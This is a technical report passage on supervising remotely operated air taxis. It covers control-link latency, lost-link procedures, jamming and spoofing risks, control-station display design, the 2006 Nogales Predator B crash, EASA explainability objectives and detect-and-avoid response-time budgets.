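Delay also affects those conversations if the aircraft relays them over its control link. The FAA's ceiling for voice delay is in effect 390 ms. With voice equipment added, RTCA's estimates are about 400 ms for ground-based links and 900 ms for geostationary ones, both above the ceiling. Hayashi and colleagues tested delays of 400, 900 and 2,000 ms in a simulation with eight retired controllers and eight remote pilots. At 2,000 ms, people talked over one another more often, and controllers' workload rose when traffic was heavy. The shorter delays caused no such problems, which suggests the ceiling is stricter than necessary for one remotely piloted aircraft, the only case simulated. A fleet could be harder to manage. Boeing and Wisk eventually want digital voice lines between controllers and the fleet's operations centre, which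 could avoid the relay through the aircraft.

### Why supervisors do not fly by hand

A pilot flying manually continually corrects small errors. When the control link is delayed, the pilot sees an out-of-date bank angle, and each correction takes time to reach the aircraft. Seeing no response, the pilot corrects further, then has to reverse the input when both corrections take effect. These attempts to steady the aircraft can start it rolling from side to side.

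*Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Zingale and Taylor, 2015) describes an FAA simulation in which eleven drone pilots took off and landed with little automation, half the time in crosswinds. The delay between their input and visible feedback was 180, 494, 750 or 1,026 ms. Performance declined as the delay grew, and delays above 494 ms clearly worsened both the flying and the pilots' ratings of how the aircraft handled. *The Effect of Control and Display Lag* (Lloyd, 2012) found that simulated landings with a 1,000 ms lag were unsafe by every measure. A 240 ms lag also made people fly worse, but they could still land.

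Similar effects appear in simpler tasks. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a ground robot first slowed down significantly when the delay was between 200 and 300 ms. Slowing down makes sense for a ground robot, but a winged aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

Better displays may help pilots cope with delay. In *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings* (Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots guided a simulated aircraft through rings on its way to land, with a two-second delay. Two of the three displays predicted the aircraft's path. The paper gives no results without delay, so readers cannot tell how much the delay affected performance. The pilots' ratings of their own workload were only weakly related to their accuracy, with correlations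 between 0.19 and 0.42, so a company should not treat pilots' assurances that they are coping as evidence that they are flying accurately.

These thresholds come from a few small simulations, mostly of aircraft that land on runways, so they are only rough guides for an air taxi. They still rule out hand-flying over a geostationary link, which adds 1.44 seconds of delay on top of the operator's reaction time. Direct radio might be fast enough for hand-flying, at least in good conditions, but the delay would have to stay short throughout the landing.

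Designers avoid the problem of delay by running the fast control loop on board. The aircraft measures its own attitude and corrects it many times a second, while the supervisor sends instructions such as "hold", "divert to the northern vertiport" or "land". An instruction to divert still works if it arrives a second late. It is also short enough for a low-capacity link. NASA's C-band radio carried at most about 35 kilobits a second for each user, while the Copenhagen researchers allowed 5 megabits a second for high-resolution video, over 140 times as much.

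EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, reached the same conclusion for instrument flight. According to GlobalSpec, its standard ED-272 assumes that remote pilots in controlled airspace do not need a throttle and stick, because high-level commands are enough. Intermediate designs, in which a pilot commands manoeuvres and software flies them, can make landings manageable despite long delays. But these designs may need long landing distances, according to Fricke and Holzapfel's *Strategies for Manual Landing of Remotely Piloted Airplanes with Large Time Delay*, and a vertiport pad does not provide that distance.

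High-level commands can still arrive too late to be safe. If the aircraft flies another 93 metres before it receives "hold here", it will hold in a different place from the one the supervisor intended. A late permission to land could reach the aircraft after someone has walked onto the pad. Each command should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the aircraft should reject it. For a hold, the supervisor should name a fixed point on the route.

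Wisk's decision to leave out the stick is reasonable on this evidence. A supervisor using a stick over a slow link could make an emergency worse, although without a stick the flight software has no manual backup.

### When an interruption becomes a lost link

ICAO's first international standards for control links became applicable in November 2026, more than five years after ICAO adopted them. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) turns them into national regulations and defines three link states. In the nominal state, the link is good enough for the remote pilot to manage the flight safely. An interruption puts the system in the decision state. If the interruption lasts longer than a set limit, called the lost link decision time, the system enters the lost link state.

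The regulations require the limit on link loss to suit the airspace but don't specify a number of seconds. If the limit is too short, harmless gaps trigger the emergency plan and alarm controllers. If it is too long, the aircraft keeps flying with nobody able to direct it and no plan started. A five-second limit would have triggered the plan during the OneWeb gap of over 20 seconds, but not during the one-second Starlink gaps in Copenhagen. An air taxi in cruise covers about 310 metres in five seconds, which is acceptable on a clear route. The limit should probably be shorter close to the pad.

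Each end of the link has to detect a failure separately. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* recommends regular "heartbeat" signals or acknowledgements for this. One direction can fail while the other still works. If the aircraft's transmitter fails, the supervisor receives nothing from it, although commands may still reach it. The heartbeat from the ground should therefore indicate whether the ground is receiving the aircraft's signals.

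If the aircraft cannot restore the connection, it follows its lost-link plan and sends code 7400. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) warned controllers that some aircraft still sent 7600, the code for a failed voice radio. Controllers can't tell from either code where the aircraft will go, so the supervisor has to give them the plan in a separate call.

Controllers want to know early what route an aircraft will fly after losing its link. FAA researchers recommended telling them about a lost link within two minutes and giving them the route at least four minutes before the aircraft turns. An air taxi flies eight nautical miles in four minutes, which could be more than a quarter of its trip, so the advice is much easier to follow if controllers already have the route. In a separate simulation of flights near airports, FAA researchers wrote lost-link plans into modified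 versions of instrument procedures, the published routes that controllers already use. Participants rated them effective.

RTCA's DO-400 sets out standard lost-link procedures for every phase of flight. They were designed above all to be predictable, so that controllers would not need to know the type of aircraft or its operator, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. The FAA had previously written such procedures into a waiver for each aircraft. It would have to adopt DO-400 before the new procedures became official guidance.

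If the signal returns during the decision state, the flight can continue. After a declared lost link, the remote pilot has to take a deliberate action to return to normal, which gives the supervisor a chance to find out where the aircraft is, what it is doing and what controllers have cleared in the meantime. The regulations also require systems to time-stamp messages, so an aircraft could discard old queued commands. The operator must log the location and probable cause of each interruption, including those that end before the limit. A cluster of short interruptions on one approach could reveal a problem before the first lost link there.

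### Continue, return or land at once

If an air taxi loses its control link over a city, continuing along the cleared route is usually the best plan. Controllers know the route, the aircraft has a reserved landing slot, and the battery plan covers the trip. Boeing and Wisk chose this option. The main danger is that the landing pad closes while nobody can send the aircraft a warning, so it must be able to detect a blocked pad and land elsewhere. A vertiport could also broadcast its status by local radio, independently of the operator's link.

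Returning to the departure point makes sense for a delivery drone with a short flight and a private base. An air taxi would have to turn back against the traffic behind it, and another aircraft may already be on its pad. After the halfway point, returning also uses more energy than continuing, ignoring wind.

Landing at once reduces the time in the air without supervision, but it exposes people on the ground to risk and leaves passengers somewhere with no staff to meet them. Landing at once is justified if something else has failed too. ICAO cautions against assuming that a lost link is a simple malfunction unrelated to other faults on the aircraft. For example, an electrical fault could disable the radio first and the motors later.

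A sensible plan for losing the link depends on the aircraft's condition. If only the link has failed, the aircraft continues to its destination. If the destination is unavailable, it goes to an alternative already in the plan. It lands at the nearest emergency site only if it may not be able to reach a vertiport. Controllers and vertiport managers should know the plan before departure, because otherwise even a safe action by the aircraft could surprise them.

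### Jamming, spoofing and losing many links at once

An attacker can jam a control link by drowning its signal in noise. Encryption does not prevent this, but a well-designed aircraft responds to jamming as it would to any other lost link. A second link on a different frequency makes jamming harder. ICAO also wants control links to use radio bands with legal protection from interference. That protection helps authorities find and stop an offender, but they probably could not do so within a 15-minute flight.

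Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. To stop spoofed commands, ICAO's standards require that the aircraft can confirm at any time that an authorised control station is controlling it. This check does not help if an attacker takes over the authorised station. Boeing and Wisk would let supervisors change a flight path only to options in an approved route database, which would limit the damage an attacker could do. The attacker could still send several aircraft to the same vertiport, so the aircraft or the vertiport should also check that a slot is free.

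False navigation signals are hard for a supervisor to notice. In 2012, a University of Texas team used false GPS signals to make a hovering drone drop towards the ground, and a safety pilot had to take over. The map in a control station normally displays the position that the aircraft reports, so the supervisor would see the same false position. Radar or another independent measurement could reveal the error.

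Jamming and spoofing are most dangerous together, because the lost-link plan relies on an accurate aircraft position. Boeing and Wisk require a backup such as inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. The errors in this calculation grow over time, so an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation also needs a local guide to the landing pad, such as a camera or ground beacon.

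A single technical fault can have similarly wide effects. In July 2025, a software failure cut off Starlink service around the world for about two and a half hours. If every air taxi over a city used one network, such a fault would disconnect the whole fleet, and spare supervisors could not help.

The possibility of many links failing at once is another reason for aircraft to continue to their destinations, where each already has a landing slot. If thirty aircraft instead return or look for the nearest pad, they compete for landing places with no one to coordinate them. But a city-wide power cut could disable the network and the vertiports together, so the operator should reserve enough emergency landing capacity for the number of aircraft in the air. It should also stop departures as soon as several links fail. Controllers need a procedure for many aircraft transmitting code 7400 (lost link)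 at once, since one supervisor cannot brief three controllers about three aircraft at the same time.

### What has to work without the link

A safety function can't depend on the link if people could be hurt before a command arrives or the link recovers. The aircraft must therefore stay stable, navigate without satellites, and avoid terrain and obstacles on its own. When the link is down, it must also use its detect-and-avoid equipment to avoid other aircraft. ICAO says authorities and operators need to agree in advance on whether automatic collision avoidance will operate during a lost link. For an air taxi carrying passengers in shared airspace, it is hard to see an acceptable alternative to automatic collision avoidance.

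The aircraft must also monitor its battery, choose a reachable landing site, and land, or abandon the landing if the pad is blocked. For the same reason, it should detect a lost link and reject invalid commands using its onboard systems. Ground equipment can assist with some of these tasks, but the aircraft needs a safe fallback for when that help stops.

A supervisor cannot override the aircraft during a link outage, so any hazard that might occur then must also have another protection. But supervisors can act before the link fails, for example by removing an emergency landing site from the aircraft's list as soon as they learn it is crowded.

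## Choosing what the remote operator sees and hears

A supervisor can remove a crowded landing site from an aircraft's list only if they know it is crowded. The control station's designers decide years in advance what a supervisor will be able to notice.

### Replacing a pilot's senses

Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues point out in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* that pilots on board check their instruments against the outside view and the feel of motion. Remote operators can't do this, so if the altitude on the screen looks steady because the data has frozen, nothing in the control room will reveal the problem.

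| What a pilot on board senses | Possible substitute | What the substitute can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and vibration | Accelerometers with alerts for unusual movement | Shaking that stays below the alert threshold |
| Sound | Motor speed and power readings, or a microphone | An odd noise before any reading leaves its normal range |
| Smell | Smoke, gas and battery-temperature sensors | Fumes that the sensors cannot detect |
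| Wide outside view | Several cameras and a traffic map | Depth, fine detail and anything outside the cameras' view |
| Passengers | Cabin camera, intercom and help button | Someone who feels ill but does not call |

Most of these substitutes alert the supervisor only when a reading crosses a limit, whereas a pilot can feel that something is wrong and start looking for the cause. Passengers can still notice a burning smell, but the hospitality staff who answer their calls need a quick way to put the report on the supervisor's screen.

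A wider picture can partly replace the outside view. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) reports experiments in which people watching 360-degree road videos reacted faster and more accurately with a headset than with a flat screen. A headset could help someone looking around one vehicle, but if it blocks out the room, it would also hide the screens for the other aircraft.

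Designers can also use touch to inform operators. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to watch for hazards around a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres a second. A vest with 40 small vibrating motors could indicate their direction, vibrating on the chest for drones above and on the abdomen for drones below. Each participant completed three trials per vehicle with screens alone, the vest alone and both together.

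| Average self-rated situation awareness | Screens alone | Vest alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, eight possible hazard positions | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone, 14 positions at three heights | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Participants rated their workload higher for the drone than for the car. The vest made no reliable difference to workload, although the study was too small to rule out a modest increase. The awareness scores need more caution because participants felt more aware with the screens off than with screens alone, even though each vibration told them only a direction. The simulation also had the exact position of every hazard, while a real detect-and-avoid system makes mistakes. A supervisor of three aircraft would also have to work out which one a vibration referred to.

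### The Nogales accident

On 25 April 2006, the remote pilot of a single-engined Predator B drone did not notice at once that its engine had stopped, although a pilot on board would have. US Customs and Border Protection was flying the drone, which had a 66-foot wingspan, from a ground station in Sierra Vista, Arizona, to patrol the Mexican border at night.

The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft. On the controlling console, the lever's middle position cut off the engine's fuel. On the other console, the same position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there. The pilot therefore had to match the levers' positions before switching control between consoles.

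That night, the pilot's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. He hurried to the camera console and skipped the checklist, leaving the lever in the middle. From recorded data, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that control moved to the second console at 3:32:57 a.m. and that an engine-failure warning appeared four seconds later (*Brief of Accident*, 2007).

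The warning appeared on a lower display that could also highlight several other faults, without ranking them by urgency. Every fault triggered the same alarm tone, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The upper display normally showed the pilot engine data, but not when the console was set up for the camera.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he came to believe the second console had frozen too. He and the technician switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft begin its lost-link plan, which included a climb to 15,000 feet, but without engine power it could only glide. It had already shut down its satellite link and transponder to save battery power, and it soon descended out of radio range. It crashed at about 3:50 a.m. within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

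The second console had not frozen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The station gave no message when a console locked up, so a pilot had to infer the lockup from data that updated slowly or stopped updating. Staff had logged 16 lockups in the previous four and a half months.

The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as the probable cause, and listed the unresolved lockups among the contributing factors. The pilot had made a serious mistake, but he had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and most of his drone experience was on the older model, which had no such lever to match. In 2004, a change of consoles had also shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft, but its crew restarted it.

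The NTSB called for clear visual and sound alerts for console lockups and engine failures, ranked by urgency. Another proposal after the accident was to block any transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. Blocking the transfer is the stronger remedy because it works even when a pilot is in a hurry. Wisk's supervisors have no levers, but a button that acts on whichever aircraft is selected could cause the same kind of error.

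### NASA's MPATH control station

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center built MPATH to study how people supervise self-flying aircraft. They based it on QGroundControl, a widely used open-source control station for small drones. A map fills most of the screen, and the operator can rearrange or collapse the panels to its right. One panel gives the status of the detect-and-avoid software, and another lists the three best emergency landing sites. Coloured bands around the aircraft's icon mark safe and unsafe directions, and the map can display the new route when the software changes the aircraft's course.

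In 2021 and 2022, Politowicz and colleagues tested an early version of MPATH with NASA's own drone operators. Six people each completed 17 simulated flights, and seven operated real drones while observers in the field kept the aircraft in sight. Everyone controlled one aircraft at a time. Afterwards, they rated 18 statements about MPATH from 1 to 7.

The operators rated its usability and interface highly and its information slightly lower. Only two questions about information scored below the midpoint, one on whether error messages explained how to fix problems and one on whether on-screen messages were clear.

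In the written comments, however, one operator reported not noticing a lost link until after the flight, and another noticed it but was told that this was normal. High ratings therefore did not mean that operators had received the most important information. Many found MPATH familiar because they already used QGroundControl, which probably raised its scores.

Operators also complained that they could not tell where an aircraft was going during an avoidance manoeuvre, or which emergency landing site it had selected. MPATH had features to show both, but the test aircraft were not set up to send the data. A company that wants to display an aircraft's planned actions must include them in the messages the aircraft sends and reserve capacity for them on the control link.

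NASA was still using MPATH in 2025 while it prepared a guide to flights with several aircraft, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025).

### One aircraft or the whole fleet

Giving each aircraft its own screen makes it hard to confuse one aircraft with another, but the supervisor has to look from screen to screen to see where they are relative to each other. A fleet view shows them all on one map, but the supervisor then has to select an aircraft before giving a command and can select the wrong one.

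In a NASA test, a researcher controlled one real and one simulated drone through MPATH. The researcher wanted clearer labels, one-click switching between aircraft and more information about the aircraft that was not selected. Pop-up alerts also interfered with switching. Politowicz and colleagues recommend that operators confirm which aircraft is selected before every command, but warn that people learn to confirm by reflex, which weakens the protection. It would help to name the aircraft and the action in the command itself, such as "Divert Aircraft 2 to the northern vertiport", and save extra confirmation for rare or irreversible actions.

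In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. The headset displayed a 3D miniature of the city, a flat map, a status board and the selected drone's camera view. The pilots relied mostly on the miniature, but used the status board for alerts and the flat map when the miniature confused them. An earlier version automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers made the transition gentler.

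The experiment suggests that different views suit different tasks. It cannot establish that a three-dimensional display is better than a conventional control station, because it did not include one for comparison. Even with all the views available, the pilots' scores on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten.

A sensible arrangement for an air-taxi supervisor is a fleet map that is always visible, with a separate panel for the selected aircraft. The map should show each aircraft's height beside its icon. MPATH's operators had to look elsewhere for height, and they also asked for a side view of the flight path.

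### Maps, cameras and old data

A map needs far less link capacity than video, but video can show things that no one thought to measure, such as a crowd at an emergency landing site. Video can also show that a drone's displayed position is wrong. When the drones in *FleetScape* lost GPS, their positions in the miniature became inaccurate, and pilots used the camera picture for precise flying.

A map is the better main display in cruise, with video available for checking a particular place. A wired camera at the vertiport would let the supervisor inspect the pad even if the aircraft's link failed. The supervisor could then warn ground staff or controllers.

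All this information is out of date to some degree. An aircraft flying at 120 knots may be more than 600 metres from its icon if its last position report is ten seconds old. MPATH's operators asked to see when each nearby aircraft's position was last updated and where the data came from. Some did not know which traffic data to trust because it was spread across separate tools.

A control station should calculate the age of position data from the time of measurement on board, because a message may take several seconds to arrive. As the data gets older, the station can fade the aircraft's icon or surround it with a growing circle of possible positions. Any estimate of the aircraft's current position should look different from a reported position. An ordinary clock on the screen doesn't show whether the data is current, since it can keep running after the data stops updating.

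Supervisors should also see when the link slows down. In *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator study of remote driving, participants who noticed a change in delay without being told about it seemed more frustrated. A delay indicator could reduce that frustration and, more importantly, help supervisors avoid sending commands too late.

A separate traffic display can also draw attention away from the main one. Aptima summarises a study in which Oregon State University researchers tracked the gaze of remote pilots at the delivery company Wing. During a single traffic conflict, the pilots looked more at the traffic display than at Wing's interface. With two conflicts, their measured workload was at its lowest but their situation awareness also fell, so a supervisor who seems to be coping easily may have missed something.

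### Ranking alerts

MPATH's operators usually received several nuisance alerts per flight. People who keep dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one without reading it. Politowicz and colleagues suggest letting operators mute alerts for a particular error for the rest of the flight, with a quick way to turn them back on.

Airliner cockpits already rank alerts as warnings, cautions or advisories. A supervisor also needs a ranking across aircraft, and severity alone is a poor basis for it. Suppose Aircraft 1 loses its link in cruise while Aircraft 2 is 20 seconds from landing on a pad that someone has just walked onto. The supervisor should deal with Aircraft 2 first, even though the lost link may be the more serious technical fault, because Aircraft 1 will follow its plan by itself. Alerts should therefore be ordered by how soon the supervisor must act, and each should name the aircraft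 and the action needed.

A pilot who tried an early version of *FleetScape* suggested reporting only the problems the automation could not solve. That would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it relies on the automation detecting its own failures. A safer version would list solved problems without an alert, so that the supervisor could still spot a pattern.

### Explanations and the work of checking them

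A supervisor who sees an aircraft turn needs to know where it is going and usually why. The display can give the reason in a few words or in detail. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested how well people understood such explanations from a group of search drones.

In the study, 78 online workers without drone experience each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with experience watched all five. In the videos, drones reported events such as mist or a person on the ground and explained how they were responding. Some reports were false. Participants then described what had happened.

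When one drone reported one real event, everyone understood it. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the online workers understood both with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The brief and detailed explanations were tested on different people watching different videos, and the gap is only a handful of participants. This result is a reason to start with short explanations, but it is weak evidence of how much they help.

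Median workload ratings were 66 and 72.5 for the two videos with one event. They rose to 86 with two events and brief explanations, and to 84.5 with two events and detailed explanations. The extra detail did not raise workload, but following two events at once apparently did. The experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the event it described, because the two always appeared together.

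Explanations can still add workload, because a responsible operator has to check them. With one event, over 80% of the online workers looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to, but with two events, only about 20% reported looking at both videos. In a third video with two events, people did not have to compare the map with camera pictures, and their median workload was only 74.

An unchecked explanation can make a wrong decision look reasonable. When a drone mistook an object for a person, five of the seven experienced participants accepted the mistake as correct. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily, but their experiment does not establish this because every video included explanations. It does show that explanations give operators little protection against false reports.

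Their display left out the detailed explanation when a drone was highly confident in its decision. This saves space, but it gives the operator less evidence when the drone is confident and wrong. One of the false mist reports came with only a brief explanation for this reason. An air taxi could instead display a short message such as "Diverting north: destination pad blocked", with the camera picture and expected battery charge one click away. The operator could then check the claim against the picture without having to search for it.

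### Returning after an interruption

A clear display doesn't help a supervisor who is talking to a controller about another aircraft. NASA designed an experiment called DRACO to measure what people lose during such interruptions. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes a plan for 30 participants with experience as pilots or drone operators.

Each participant watches ten-minute MPATH recordings of two or four air taxis. Some recordings play without interruption for comparison, and the others stop for short or long interruptions, at a high or low rate. During each interruption, the participant does a memory task, deciding whether a symbol is in the same place as it was three steps earlier. At three points in each trial, the researchers ask about the aircraft, including their positions, heights and headings.

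The researchers expect longer interruptions to make people's knowledge less accurate, though less so for those who understand the operation well. They also expect more frequent interruptions and more aircraft to reduce awareness. By October 2024, they had tested eight people but reported no results, so DRACO does not show how many interruptions a supervisor can tolerate.

Earlier studies that Chancey and Politowicz review gave mixed results. In one, students watched up to three videos at once. Those who were interrupted understood the situation less well, but were not significantly worse at perceiving individual facts. A supervisor who returns to an aircraft may therefore need help understanding what a change means, as well as the latest readings.

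A timeline of missed events might help remote operators. Scott, Sasangohar and Cummings (2008) built one for people supervising teams in complex missions, but their first user study gave mixed results, including longer recovery times. Reading a history takes time, so a short list of changes that still matter may work better. A company should test any such aid before relying on it.

### Meeting EASA's objectives

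EASA sets ten explainability objectives for AI-based systems, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. A company first identifies which of the system's outputs need an explanation (EXP-10). The remaining objectives cover how to explain those outputs, but have no numerical pass marks. The table pairs each of these objectives with evidence that would show a company has met it.

| EASA objective | Convincing evidence |
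|---|---|
| Explanations are clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) | Supervisors can correctly say what the aircraft is doing and what they need to do |
| Users can judge whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12) | Supervisors accept sound decisions and reject faulty ones in tests that include both |
| The amount of detail suits the task and user, who can adjust it where the system allows (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Performance holds up in busy periods, including with the settings users choose |
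| Explanations come at the right time, with more on request (EXP-15, EXP-16) | Supervisors understand the message while an override could still work |
| Explanations are valid (EXP-17) | In simulation, removing the stated reason changes the decision |
| Users know how to respond when the system leaves its safe operating conditions or loses confidence (EXP-18, EXP-19) | Trained supervisors take the correct action in time |

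EASA recognises that more detail can improve understanding but takes effort to process, and recommends concise explanations when time is short. An explanation should come before an action that affects the conduct of the flight, except in an emergency, when it can come afterwards. An air taxi should therefore announce a planned diversion before turning, but if it has to avoid another aircraft, it should do so before explaining.

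Three further objectives cover situation awareness, mainly for Level 2B systems. The software should build its own picture of the situation (HF-01), strengthen the user's awareness (HF-02) and support a shared understanding (HF-03). EASA also wants the software to be able to change its picture at the user's request.

Letting a supervisor correct the software's picture of the landing pad could be dangerous. Suppose the supervisor believes the pad is clear, but the aircraft's camera detects a person on it. If the supervisor could override the software without checking first, the aircraft might land on someone. The control station should display the disagreement, and the aircraft should hold, if its battery allows, until the supervisor has checked.

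To test shared awareness, a company could pause a simulation without warning and ask the supervisor what is happening. It should compare the answers with both the software's picture and the actual state of the simulation. Agreement with the software is not enough, because the supervisor may have believed a false report on the screen.

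## Checking that a human can act in time

A supervisor can understand what the screen shows and still act too late. Designers can check for this on paper with a time budget, which subtracts the time each step of an intervention takes from the time available. An alert has to reach the control station, and the supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do, consult air traffic control if the rules require it, and enter a command. The aircraft then needs time to carry out the command.

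Detect and avoid is the best case to learn from, because NASA spent years timing pilots while RTCA wrote the standards for it.

### The separation that the alerts protect

US rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft and leave the distance to their judgement, but software needs a specific number. For large drones, RTCA set the distance at 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. It also added a time rule that moves the boundary outwards when the other aircraft is within about 35 seconds of its closest approach. The software is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

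If two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 240 knots, the time rule puts the boundary about 2.5 nautical miles out. A small radar that detects traffic at 3 miles would leave about seven seconds before the aircraft crossed that boundary. Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested smaller zones for traffic without a working transponder in *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*. The one NASA carried forward with RTCA is 2,200 feet by 450 feet, with no time rule. Traffic with a transponder is much easier to handle because the simulated drone could detect it at 20 nautical miles, or five minutes away at 240 knots.

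The software predicts when the other aircraft will cross the boundary and alerts the pilot in stages.

| Alert | Predicted time to loss of well clear | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | No loss predicted | Watch the traffic |
| Corrective | 60 seconds or less | Get approval from air traffic control, then manoeuvre |
| Warning | 30 seconds or less | Manoeuvre at once and tell controllers afterwards |

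The standard for large drones uses 55 and 25 seconds. A newer system that NASA (2023) tested for air taxis gives its first alert about 90 seconds before the closest approach and commands a particular manoeuvre at about 30 seconds. Those tests assumed a pilot on board.

### How quickly pilots respond

Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, splits a pilot's response into two parts. The first, from the alert to the pilot's first attempt to change course, covers noticing, understanding and deciding. After a warning, it averaged 3.8 to 4.8 seconds, depending on the display. The second part, entering the change and sending it, averaged 4.2 to 6.1 seconds.

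*Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System* (Rorie, Fern and colleagues, 2017) later tested the draft standard's minimum display with 16 military drone pilots. *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons* (Monk, 2020) gave nine military drone pilots simulated radars with four different ranges.

| Simulation | Average response to a corrective alert | Average response to a warning |
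|---|---|---|
| Fern, four displays | 18–27 s | 8–10 s |
| Rorie and colleagues, two displays | 18–19 s | 8–12 s |
| Monk and colleagues, radar range 3.5 nautical miles | 12–13 s | 8.5 s |
| Monk, radar ranges 1.5–3 nautical miles | 10–11 s | 7 s |

Pilots respond more slowly to corrective alerts partly because they call air traffic control first. They also seem to adjust to the time they have, since they responded faster when the radar range was shorter. The FAA's *AC 90-48D CHG 1* allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot on board who has to spot the other aircraft by eye, so a remote pilot with a good alert is not obviously slower than a pilot in a cockpit.

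However, these pilots knew traffic was coming. Monk's pilots met four conflicts in every 45-minute session. *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display* (Williams, 2019) describes an FAA experiment that made the encounters less expected. The 32 pilots were told that their main job was to find and photograph fires. During the flight, two aircraft approached closely enough to require a manoeuvre, one with the alert sound on and one with it off.

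When the alert included a sound, pilots took an average of 21 seconds to start manoeuvring the aircraft, which usually included the time to call controllers. Without sound, they took 40 seconds. Pilots never noticed the alert in five of the 64 encounters, all of which had no sound and no alert box in the pilot's main field of view. Even with sound, 28% of encounters ended in a loss of well clear, compared with 3% in the 2017 NASA simulation. Half of Williams's pilots had a display that didn't suggest manoeuvres, which probably explains part of the difference. Williams concluded that the standard's alert times could stay the same for displays that do suggest manoeuvres.

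Pilots would probably respond more slowly on a real shift. The pilots in the study by Monk and colleagues called their performance "as good as it gets" and expected long shifts, link delay and busier radio channels to slow them down. In *Multi-UAS HITL*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) found that when two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond for the aircraft they had selected and about 30 seconds for the other one. Those figures exclude one pilot, an extreme outlier for slow responses and lost separation. An air-taxi company has to rely on its slowest supervisor too, so it should plan for slow responses as well as average ones.

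### One encounter, second by second

Suppose an air taxi and a small aircraft without a transponder are flying straight toward each other at the same height, each at 120 knots. The air taxi's radar establishes a reliable track at 3 nautical miles. The gap closes at 240 knots, or 4 nautical miles a minute, so they will collide 45 seconds later.

The easiest way to check is to work backwards from the manoeuvre. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 degrees a second as the nominal rate for an avoidance turn. At 120 knots, that gives a turn radius of about 3,900 feet. After 20 seconds, the air taxi has turned through 60 degrees and moved about 1,900 feet sideways, and the aircraft pass 2,200 feet apart. By this geometry, the turn has to begin 21 seconds before the projected collision.

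The table subtracts the time taken by the other steps, in seconds, for four detection ranges. It uses the warning response time for the slowest of Fern's displays and RTCA's estimate of the delay on a ground-based link. Monk and colleagues assume that coordination with controllers takes at least 15 seconds.

| Step | 3 nautical miles | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to collision | 45 | 37.5 | 30 | 15 |
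| Turning far enough | −21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| Control link, both directions | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Noticing, understanding, deciding | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Entering and sending the command | −6.1 | −6.1 | −6.1 | −6.1 |
| **Time left** | **13** | **5.5** | **−2** | **−17** |
| Consulting air traffic control first | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| **Time left after consulting** | **−2** | **−9.5** | **−17** | **−32** |

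If the radar first detects traffic 3 miles away, a supervisor who turns the aircraft and then tells controllers has 13 seconds to spare, but one who asks permission first is two seconds late. Asking first works only if the radar detects the traffic at least about 3.1 miles away. Turning first works down to about 2.1 miles, and any closer than that the aircraft has to act alone. At 1 mile, the supervisor's command would arrive about four seconds before the collision, but the aircraft needs roughly ten seconds of turning just to pass 500 feet away.

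NASA's results fit this reasonably well. Monk's pilots lost well clear in none of the encounters at 3 miles, 3% at 2.5, 17% at 2 and 72% at 1.5. NASA recommended a minimum range of 2.5 miles if a human makes the decision. The match is partly luck, because NASA's simulated drone turned at 7 degrees a second and the closing speeds varied.

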